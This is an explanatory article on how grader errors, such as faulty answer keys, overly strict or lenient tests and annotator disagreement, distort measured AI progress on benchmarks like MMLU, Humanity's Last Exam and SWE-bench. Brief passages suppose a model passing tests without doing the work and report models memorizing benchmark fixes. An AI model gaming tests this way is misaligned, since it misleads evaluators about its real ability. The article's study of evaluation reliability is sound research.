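# How the limits of human evaluators distort measured trends in AI progress

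## How a grader's errors enter a trend line

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by giving successive systems the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and plotting the scores against the systems' release dates. Companies and governments use these plots to judge how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend them to estimate when AI systems will be able to do, for example, a month of a programmer's work. Each point on the plot depends on people's judgement of which answers are correct. Sometimes people read the answers themselves, but more often they write answer keys, tests and marking schemes that a computer applies. They make mistakes and disagree with each other, and on some tasks they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Their errors in individual marks carry through to the score, the trend and the forecast.

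### From a task to a forecast

Nearly every measured trend comes about the same way. Someone sets a task, a system answers it, and a grader marks the answer. The grader is the person or software that decides whether an output is correct or good. The share of answers the grader accepts becomes the system's score, and the scores of successive systems form a trend, which someone then extrapolates.

The simplest grader is an answer key, a list of reference answers. MMLU, an exam for language models in subjects from history to genetics, uses one. Programming benchmarks usually run the system's code against a set of tests. Essays and other open-ended work are graded by a person or by a judge model, a language model that grades other models' outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe judge models as a cheap and scalable alternative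 to human graders, and note that evaluators commonly report the raw fraction of answers that the judge accepts. People still grade some tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

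Changing the grader can change the score a lot. In the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking new systems, METR reports that AI agents' performance "drops substantially" when it scores their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check.

Scores on a single exam can track progress for only a short time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. After that, the companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that leading systems scored so near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguished them.

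Two measures make longer trends possible. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI system should succeed at a stated rate. METR computes it from human baselines, which are measured attempts by people at the same tasks the AI systems get. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the usual 50% version as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. The second measure is a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, likens to a general IQ score. Naam, who criticizes both measures, also reports a rule of thumb: among the models METR has tested, about five index points went with one doubling of the time horizon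 at 80% success.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Witkin quotes and disputes this judgement in *Against the METR graph*. Timothy B. Lee calculates that if task length keeps doubling every six or seven months, AI systems should manage tasks that take 40 working hours in 2027 and a working month in 2028. The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

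Composite indices also feed into forecasts. In November 2026 METR reported that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the finding. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's report became the most influential new evidence in a wave of alarm among AI safety researchers. The article quotes one prominent forecaster as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors. Others contest many of the premises, but the forecast does depend indirectly on the marks that graders gave to answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) acknowledge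 the difficulty in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The score relation

A grader can go wrong in two ways. It can reject a correct answer, or it can accept an incorrect one. Three quantities are enough to work out what this does to a score:

- *a*, the true success rate, is the share of a system's answers that really are correct.
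- *s*, the grader's true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct.
- *f*, the grader's false-positive rate, is the share of incorrect answers that it marks correct.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them are correct, so *a* = 0.90. Take a fairly good grader with *s* = 0.93 and *f* = 0.02. (These values, and all the worked numbers below that have no source attached, are illustrations.) Of the 900 correct answers the grader accepts 837. Of the 100 incorrect ones it accepts 2. The system scores 839 out of 1,000, or 83.9%. In general the accepted answers are a share *sa* that deserve it plus a share *f*(1 − *a*) that do not, and collecting the terms gives

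**observed score = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*a***

This is the expected score, and actual scores on a test with few questions will vary around it. The formula is much older than AI benchmarks. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship" and traces the correction based on it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues derive the same formula for judge models.

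The measured score rises linearly with the system's true accuracy. A system that gets everything right scores *s*, the grader ceiling, which is the highest score any system could get from that grader. If it gets everything wrong, it still scores *f*. Every true gain is multiplied by (*s* − *f*), here 0.91, so ten points of real improvement raise the measured score by 9.1 points.

The measured score also equals the true score at one point, where *a* = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*). The grader overestimates systems below that point and underestimates those above it. For the grader in the example, this point is about 22%. Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with a much more lenient judge, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, for which it is 75%. A trend that runs from early, weak systems below the point to later, strong ones above it therefore comes out too flat.

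A factor of 0.91 does little harm in the middle of the scale but a lot near the top. If the true success rate rises from 90% to 99%, the observed score rises from 83.9% to 92.1%, a gain of 8.2 percentage points instead of 9. But the true failure rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while the observed failure rate only about halves, from 16.1% to 7.9%. The true odds, meaning successes per failure, rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99, while the observed odds rise about 2.2-fold, from 5.2 to 11.6. Odds matter here because METR, like many others who model test results, fits a logistic curve to success rates, and a logistic curve is a straight line in the logarithm of the odds.

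The table shows four imaginary systems, all marked by the same grader. Each system's odds of success are about ten times those of the one before.

| True success rate | True odds | Observed score | Observed odds | Apparent gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 47.5% | 0.9 | – |
| 90% | 9 | 83.9% | 5.2 | 5.8-fold |
| 99% | 99 | 92.1% | 11.6 | 2.2-fold |
| 99.9% | 999 | 92.9% | 13.1 | 1.1-fold |

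Progress in the second column is steady. Someone who saw only the observed scores would conclude that it had nearly stopped.

MMLU is close to a real example. According to Timothy B. Lee, around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score much above 93% is impossible. If a perfect system is marked wrong on each of those questions, *s* is about 0.935. If *f* stays at 0.02, which is a guess, GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% corresponds to a true success rate of about 96%, and GPT-4o's 88.7%, from a year earlier, to about 95%. The correction more than doubles the apparent improvement, because the newer model made 13% fewer errors than the older one on the raw scores and about 31% fewer on the corrected ones. This is a rough calculation, and the gap between the two scores is small enough that it could be noise.

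Judge models can have error rates of a similar size. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94, so *s* = 0.871 and *f* = 0.032. On a benchmark with a grader like that, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 87%.

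Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can solve for the true success rate: *a* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this formula, with the condition that *s* be larger than *f*, meaning that the grader does better than chance. Measuring *s* and *f* requires marking a sample of answers carefully and comparing the grader's verdicts with those marks. For their lenient judge, with an observed score of 30%, Lee and colleagues find that it takes about 200 such answers to get an uncertainty interval narrower than ten points. Near the ceiling, even small errors in *s* matter. An observed 92.1% means 99% true success if *s* is 0.93, but only about 97% if *s* is 0.95, which is three times the failure rate. The method also treats the careful human verdict as the truth, so it doesn't help on tasks that people cannot mark reliably.

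### When the grader changes with the system

So far we have assumed that *s* and *f* stay fixed as systems improve. Fixed error rates distort a trend but cannot reverse it, because a better system still gets a higher expected score as long as *s* exceeds *f*. This is no longer guaranteed when the error rates depend on which system is being graded.

Suppose true success rises from 90% to 95%, while *s* falls from 0.93 to 0.88. The first system scores 83.9% and the second 83.7%. The failure rate has halved, but the measured score barely changes, so the trend line shows a false plateau. This can happen even if the answer key stays the same, because *s* is an average over the answers a system gets right, and a stronger system gets more of the difficult questions right. If the key has more mistakes on difficult questions, or if the tests reject sound solutions that their writers had not thought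 of, *s* falls as the system improves.

The opposite error produces false progress. If true success stays at 60% while *f* rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the score climbs from 57% to 64% although the system is no better at the task. A newer model might raise *f* by writing wrong answers that look more convincing to a hurried reader, or by finding a way to pass a test without doing the work.

A grader's error rates can shift from one system to the next. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark the answers of two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor of MMLU, and computed *s* − *f*, known as Youden's J, for each. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the values in mathematics were close, at 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, but in biology they were 0.18 and 0.53. At the biology values, a true gain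 of ten points would show as about two points for Gemma 3 and about five for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates can make matters worse. When Fiedler did this, one comparison came out negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. The large gap is between two models of one period in one subject, so it does not establish a trend, and the judge was fairly stable in mathematics. But trend lines compare systems that are years apart, usually without measuring the grader's error rates again for each one.

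### Three readings of a flat curve

Imagine three benchmarks on which the best systems have been stuck at 88% for a year.

On the first, the grader has *s* = 0.93 and *f* = 0.02, every question has an answer, and the systems have levelled off at 94.5% correct. This is a capability plateau, meaning that the systems really have stopped improving at these tasks. A system that learned to do the rest could still score up to 93%.

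On the second, the systems get everything right, but *s* is only 0.88. This is a grader ceiling, which means the scores cannot show any further improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, as a case where the evaluation caused the plateau, not the systems. OpenAI reported that many of the problems models often failed had tests that reject working solutions.

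The third benchmark has the same grader as the first, but nobody can answer 5.5% of its questions because, for example, they leave out a necessary fact or contradict themselves. The systems answer all the rest correctly. Better marking would not raise the score, since the flawed questions have no correct answer for the grader to accept. The benchmark's owners would have to repair or remove them.

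Neither the scores nor the clustering of the leading systems distinguishes these cases. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, using an index of how tightly the top scores cluster relative to their statistical noise. They distinguish saturation proper, where the top scores are also near the benchmark's ceiling, from stagnation, where the scores only cluster. But they use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, and say that reliable estimates of the real one are rarely available. The count of 29 therefore shows how many benchmarks have lost much of their power to rank the best systems, but not how many of those systems have stopped improving. Statistical tests can narrow the possibilities, but the simplest check is to read the answers that the grader rejected. On the first benchmark, a little under half of them are wrong,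 and the rest are correct answers that the grader missed. On the second, all of them are correct. On the third, many belong to questions for which no one can write down a right answer.

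## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Since 2025, several teams have reviewed the rejected answers on well-known benchmarks and checked the corresponding questions. They judged anywhere from about 4% of the questions faulty on one carefully vetted science exam to more than 40% of the physics questions on another. Most of these faults cause correct answers to be marked wrong, which lowers *s*, but some cause wrong answers to be marked correct, which raises *f*.

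### How the mistakes get in

Many benchmarks reuse material written for another purpose. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a bug report with the code change that fixed the bug, and the tests that came with the change are used to grade the AI system's solution. The system sees the report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests.

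OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of faulty tests. In one, a user wanted a diagram tool to use Python's type hints. The developers' fix included a new function called get_annotation, which the user's request never mentions. The tests import this function by name, so a working solution without it fails with an import error. In the other example, the developers fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The problem description covers only one of these faults, but the tests cover all three.

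Written exams have other faults. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they offered $500,000 in prizes, tried each submission on several leading language models, and kept the questions that the models got wrong. These questions, about 13,000 in all, went to reviewers with graduate degrees. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

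A filter like this concentrates errors, because correct answers to a question with a wrong key are marked wrong, which makes the question look hard. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21% before human review.

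The software that compares an answer with the key also makes errors. In a case from Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), the key was "$5" and the software marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.

Researchers have known about such problems for years. Experts rechecked MMLU and published MMLU-Redux, which identifies erroneous and ambiguous questions. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) test their own error detector against MMLU-Redux. They also cite studies from 2018 that found the opposite fault in datasets where a system had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The way those datasets were made left verbal cues that let a system do fairly well without seeing the first sentence.

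### The last questions on GPQA Diamond

Grading errors matter most when scores are near the top of the scale. The best systems have reached that point on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its makers took more care than most and kept only questions that two independent experts had answered correctly. But *FindTheFlaws* (2025) gave the questions to new experts, most of them with PhDs, and set seven aside as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers.

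A system that scores 50% on *GPQA Diamond* misses 99 questions, and at most seven of those are doubtful. The best score listed on Vals AI's leaderboard for the test in September 2026 was 95.45%, or 189 correct answers. Up to seven of that system's nine misses could be on doubtful questions, so its failure rate on the other 191 questions could be anything from 1% to nearly 5%. The system in fourth place answered two fewer questions correctly.

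An answer key can be disputed without being wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies six GPQA Diamond questions on which weaker models guess almost at random and stronger ones agree on an answer that differs from the key. The key may be wrong, or the stronger models may be choosing a wrong option that the question writer designed to be tempting. Only a specialist could tell which. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, and the research institute Epoch AI calls it "clearly saturated".

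### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with the published literature. According to The Decoder, the lab judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set.

A larger audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check all 2,500 questions, compared the answer keys with repeated attempts by several models, and left the decision to in-house experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689.

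The figure of 1,143 overstates the damage to scores because it includes questions where only the worked explanation had an error, and graders ignore the explanation. The scores allow a better estimate. On text-only questions, GPT-5.2 rose 9.9 points on the whole exam (from 33.4% to 43.3%) and 38.1 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed (from 14.4% to 52.5%). If the changed questions account for the whole rise, they make up about 26% of the exam (9.9 divided by 38.1). The same calculation gives 26%, close to FutureHouse's figure, for four of the other six models.

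After the corrections, all seven models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for instance, scored 43% on them and 29% overall. One explanation is that many of the changed questions were fairly easy and had passed the difficulty filter only because their keys were wrong. Another is that the correctors, who could see the models' answers, favored those answers.

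At least one correction is debatable. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because drafting and checking round numbers slightly differently on real hardware. The new answer is 100%, which is true in theory.

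Physicists based mainly at Yale found even more to correct. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut the exam's text-only physics questions from 202 to 116, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. To save effort, they examined only questions that this model had failed on every attempt and did not check those it had passed. Deleting 86 failures would by itself raise the score to about 82%, so the rise depends on the team having judged those 86 questions correctly. Scores rose less for the two models whose failures had not guided the selection. Claude Fable 5 gained 29 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24, compared with 31 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

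Their result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is cleaner because they used the same grader throughout and dropped only one problem. They repaired 29 others, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs were changes such as adding a missing boundary condition, and the team says it did not simplify the physics.

The official answers to a third set, CritPt, are not public, so the physicists derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on 56 problems, before anyone had repaired the wording, but its published score on the full set of 70 was 32.3%. Either the official grader rejects many correct answers or the two sets of answers disagree, and finding out which would require access to both sets.

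### Faults that hit some systems harder

If bad questions lower every system's score by about the same number of points, they lower a trend line without changing its shape much. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam had nearly this effect. The seven models' scores spanned 20.5 points before the corrections and 19.2 after. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, reports a similar result. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 of the answer keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined each one Claude rejected. Removing the 125 questions whose keys both reviewers rejected raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two models were no longer tied.

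Faults in answer matching can affect systems much more unevenly. On PHYBench, another benchmark that the Yale team audited, a program grades answers by how closely the formula resembles the one in the key. It gave no credit for P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18, although the two are equal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% with this grader, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then removed 13 of the 100 problems and graded the rest with a judge model, and both systems scored about 90%. Most of the change must come from the grading, since removing 13 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed could have raised its score only to about 30%. A trend line through the original scores would have shown a large gap in ability between two systems that were about equally good at the problems. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek-R1 similarly moved from third lowest to second place after researchers corrected a benchmark.

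### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench's faults by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on this set rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the systems or the dataset were limiting progress.

It took the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team re-checked every issue they raised. They judged 59.4% of the 138 problems to be flawed:

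- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no system could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best system would be only about 14 problems short of it.

But systems do pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. If a system's score of 80.9% included 31 such passes, it would have solved only about 89% of the 418 sound problems, leaving about 44 unsolved. A score just under the ceiling therefore doesn't prove that a system has no room left to improve.

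In at least one case GPT-5.2 seems to have memorized the answer. The tests for a problem in the Django software required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description does not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they could reproduce about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes word for word.

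Memory of this kind changes the grader's error rates. A system that remembers the original fix will use the names that the tests expect, so the same tests have a higher *s* for it than for a system that works out the solution itself. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### Scores above the ceiling

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and 731 of them are public. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. In the first group, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged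 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

It counted four kinds of defect: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit something the tests require, prompts that mislead, and tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The last kind raises scores instead of lowering them. The February audit had no category for it and was unlikely to find it among problems that o3 kept failing.

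If no system could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 66% or 73%, depending on the count of broken tasks. The best system scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The table shows how much of the excess the lenient tests could explain.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
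| Passes above that ceiling | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main defect is a lenient test | 30 | 69 |
| Ceiling if those tasks can be passed | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Passes still above the ceiling | 26 | 36 |

Lenient tests could explain over half of the excess on the first count and about two thirds on the second. They also account for most of the disagreement between the reviewers, who differ by only ten tasks if we exclude those with lenient tests. At least 26 passes on tasks that should be close to impossible remain unexplained. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the best system solved every task it fairly could. If it solved 90% of them, it also passed about half of the other 180 on the engineers' count.

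Exposure in training could account for some of these passes. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for it with the same method as before and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But a model could pass without reproducing the complete fix if it has memorized the one name that a test requires.

A model might also guess the name. A test that requires get_annotation rejects many good solutions, but a programmer who follows the project's naming habits could choose the same name. "Broken" then means that a correct solution often fails, so the maximum score depends on chance.

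The audit may also have marked some sound tasks as broken. To explain all the remaining passes, 15% of the relevant verdicts would have to be wrong on the first count and 20% on the second, assuming again that the best system solved everything else. When Stanford researchers used statistics and a language model to flag suspect questions on nine benchmarks, a similar share of the flags, 16%, were false alarms. OpenAI's rate should be lower because its tasks had already been through a human review. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know which of the tasks marked as broken the best system passed and read its solutions.

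Broken tasks can't explain all of the measured improvement on SWE-bench Pro. Even if the best system passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, it also solved 338 of the other 482, or 70%. The system that scored 23.3% passed only about 170 tasks, so it solved at most 35% of the sound ones. The pass rate on sound tasks at least roughly doubled in eight months, unless memorised solutions inflated it there too.

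### Developers as auditors

OpenAI and Alibaba both have an interest in these results, because a developer that shows a test to be faulty can blame the test for its model's failures. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also chose to examine the problems that its own model had trouble with.

Some of what the two companies reported did not benefit them. OpenAI disclosed that its own model had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. It also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it, even though scores on that benchmark had climbed to 80%. Alibaba's corrections raised the score of its own Qwen3-Max-Thinking by eight or nine points, no more than the average for the seven models.

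Auditors with less at stake have reached similar conclusions. The Yale physicists make none of the models they tested, and they removed a larger share of questions from Humanity's Last Exam than the share of tasks OpenAI called broken on either coding benchmark. This makes it more believable that hard benchmarks contain many faults, but it does not confirm OpenAI's counts, because neither the physicists nor FutureHouse examined the coding tasks. Outsiders could examine them, since the SWE-bench Verified problems and the projects they come from are public.

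Independent auditors can still bias the result by reading only the failures, as the physicists did on Humanity's Last Exam, because such an audit can hardly lower a score. The medical audit partly checks for this bias, since it included 60 questions picked at random from those that all twelve models had solved. Its published counts imply that it rejected at most six of these 60, compared with at least 59 of the 107 that every model had missed. Faults do seem to cluster among the failures, at least on medical questions.

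However, the auditor there was a language model and may share the mistakes of the models it was checking. On 94 of the missed questions, eight or more models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and in 45 of those cases the auditor gave it too. The team has released the rejected questions for clinicians to review.

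## Questions on which qualified people disagree

Correcting an answer key helps only if the question has one right answer. On some questions, competent people who read carefully still choose different answers. The benchmark's makers then have to decide whose answer counts, and their decision sets the highest score a system can reach.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

Much of the research on this concerns natural language inference, a test of language understanding. A system reads two sentences, assumes the first is true, and labels the second as true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

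In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 such pairs and explained every label. In one pair, the first sentence says that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment and gave a reason unrelated to either sentence. When the four reviewed all the explanations at least a month later, they all rejected that one, including the person who wrote it, so this was an error that more care would have prevented.

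Some disagreements between evaluators would remain even if they took more care. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. In one example, the first sentence describes someone gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second says that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, and fifty chose "neutral", meaning that it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

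A year earlier, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such splits are just noise. They asked 50 people per sentence pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Noise would scatter the ratings around a single value. Most of the 496 pairs fit that pattern, but 20% had a substantial second cluster, and models with more than one cluster generally predicted held-out ratings better. Showing people a paragraph instead of a sentence made their ratings more spread out, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

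Annotators can split over a question that has only one defensible answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task where typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario. Asking people to review their own labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, is more informative than the split alone. Their annotators had given 500 pairs a total of 878 labels, counting each label once per pair. After the review, 129 of these labels were no longer supported by anyone who had chosen them. Without those labels, the pairs still had 1.5 different labels each on average. Mistakes and real disagreement were both common, at least in this sample, which came from pairs already known to divide people.

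### The ceiling depends on the target

Suppose 70% of qualified annotators answer A to a question and 30% answer B. A system scored against one annotator picked at random can expect to be right at most 70% of the time, by always answering A. If the benchmark uses the majority vote as its answer key, the same system can score 100%.

Most answer keys come from a small panel, and the panel's majority can differ by chance from the majority of annotators in general. The table shows how a system that always answers A would score on average over many such questions.

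| Scored against | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 70% |
| Majority of three annotators | 78% |
| Majority of five annotators | 84% |
| Majority of 101 annotators | over 99.9% |

Once the panel has voted, a system could in principle score 100%. But to score above 84% on questions with a five-person panel, it would have to reproduce the chance variation in how the panel voted.

If "correct" means the answer that most annotators would give, the single annotator is a grader with *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3 in the score relation. A system that gives this answer ten percentage points more often gains only four points on its measured score.

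Nie and colleagues measured how much the target matters in practice. They took sentence pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI, and collected 100 new labels for each pair. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether this implies that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted 3 to 2 for entailment, while the new ones voted 93 to 7 for neutral.

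They then had a separate group of people label 200 of the MNLI pairs and scored the group's majority answers as they would a model's. The group got 66% against the old labels and 86% against the new ones. RoBERTa-large, one of the best language models of the time, got 67% and 64% on the full set of MNLI pairs. It therefore scored about the same as people on the old labels but more than 20 points lower on the new ones. The model was trained on labels of the old kind, which may have raised its score against the old labels. These pairs were also an extreme case. They made up about 16% of the MNLI development set, and the new majorities changed only about 5% of that set's labels.

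### Agreement between annotators

Benchmark makers often report inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often qualified people give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two people match. It can be high by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)**

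Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random, each at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In this invented example, Ann and Ben each review two batches of 100 answers and decide whether to accept each answer.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 80 |
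| Only Ann accepts | 15 | 10 |
| Only Ben accepts | 5 | 10 |
| Both reject | 35 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In batch 1, Ann accepts 60 of 100 answers and Ben accepts 50, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. In batch 2, they each accept 90 of 100, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The same raw agreement is therefore well above chance in batch 1 but slightly below it in batch 2.

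Neither measure separates mistakes from real disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two people, and got 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when they kept only labels that the annotators still supported on review, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators supported. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same repeated judgements to estimate how much of the variation comes from difficult items and how much from lasting differences between annotators.

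An AI system can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although many researchers have treated agreement between people as a ceiling for AI systems. If 70% of annotators answer A to a question and 30% answer B, two random annotators will both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so they will agree 58% of the time. A system that always answers A will agree with a random annotator 70% of the time.

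Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They trained a simple model on labels from two noisy annotators and compared F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 0.67 on average against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other, because it learned the tendency they shared and not their noise. Its lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it settled on a compromise between them. The lead could disappear when the annotators relied on information that the model lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems that had outscored human agreement. Retiring a benchmark once systems reach the level of human agreement may therefore discard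 a test that could still measure progress.

### Estimating the error that no system can remove

A better ceiling would come from the full spread of opinion on each item, but most datasets have only a few labels per item. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined what one can conclude from so few. The main test was on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, with 3.4 annotators per comment on average. The target was the label of one random annotator. The method has five steps:

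1. For each comment, estimate what share of annotators would choose each label. The lowest possible error rate is one minus the largest share, and the average over all comments is the irreducible error.
2. Repeat the estimate with several statistical methods that correct differently for the small number of labels.
3. Compute the irreducible error from one group of annotators and score the system against another, so that accidents in one set of labels do not affect both figures.
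4. Estimate how often each annotator labels carelessly, and remove that part of the disagreement.
5. Accept only claims that hold under the most cautious combination of these choices.

Inoshita also derives a bound from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory that links the spread of the labels to the lowest possible error rate *e*:

***H* ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*K* − 1)**

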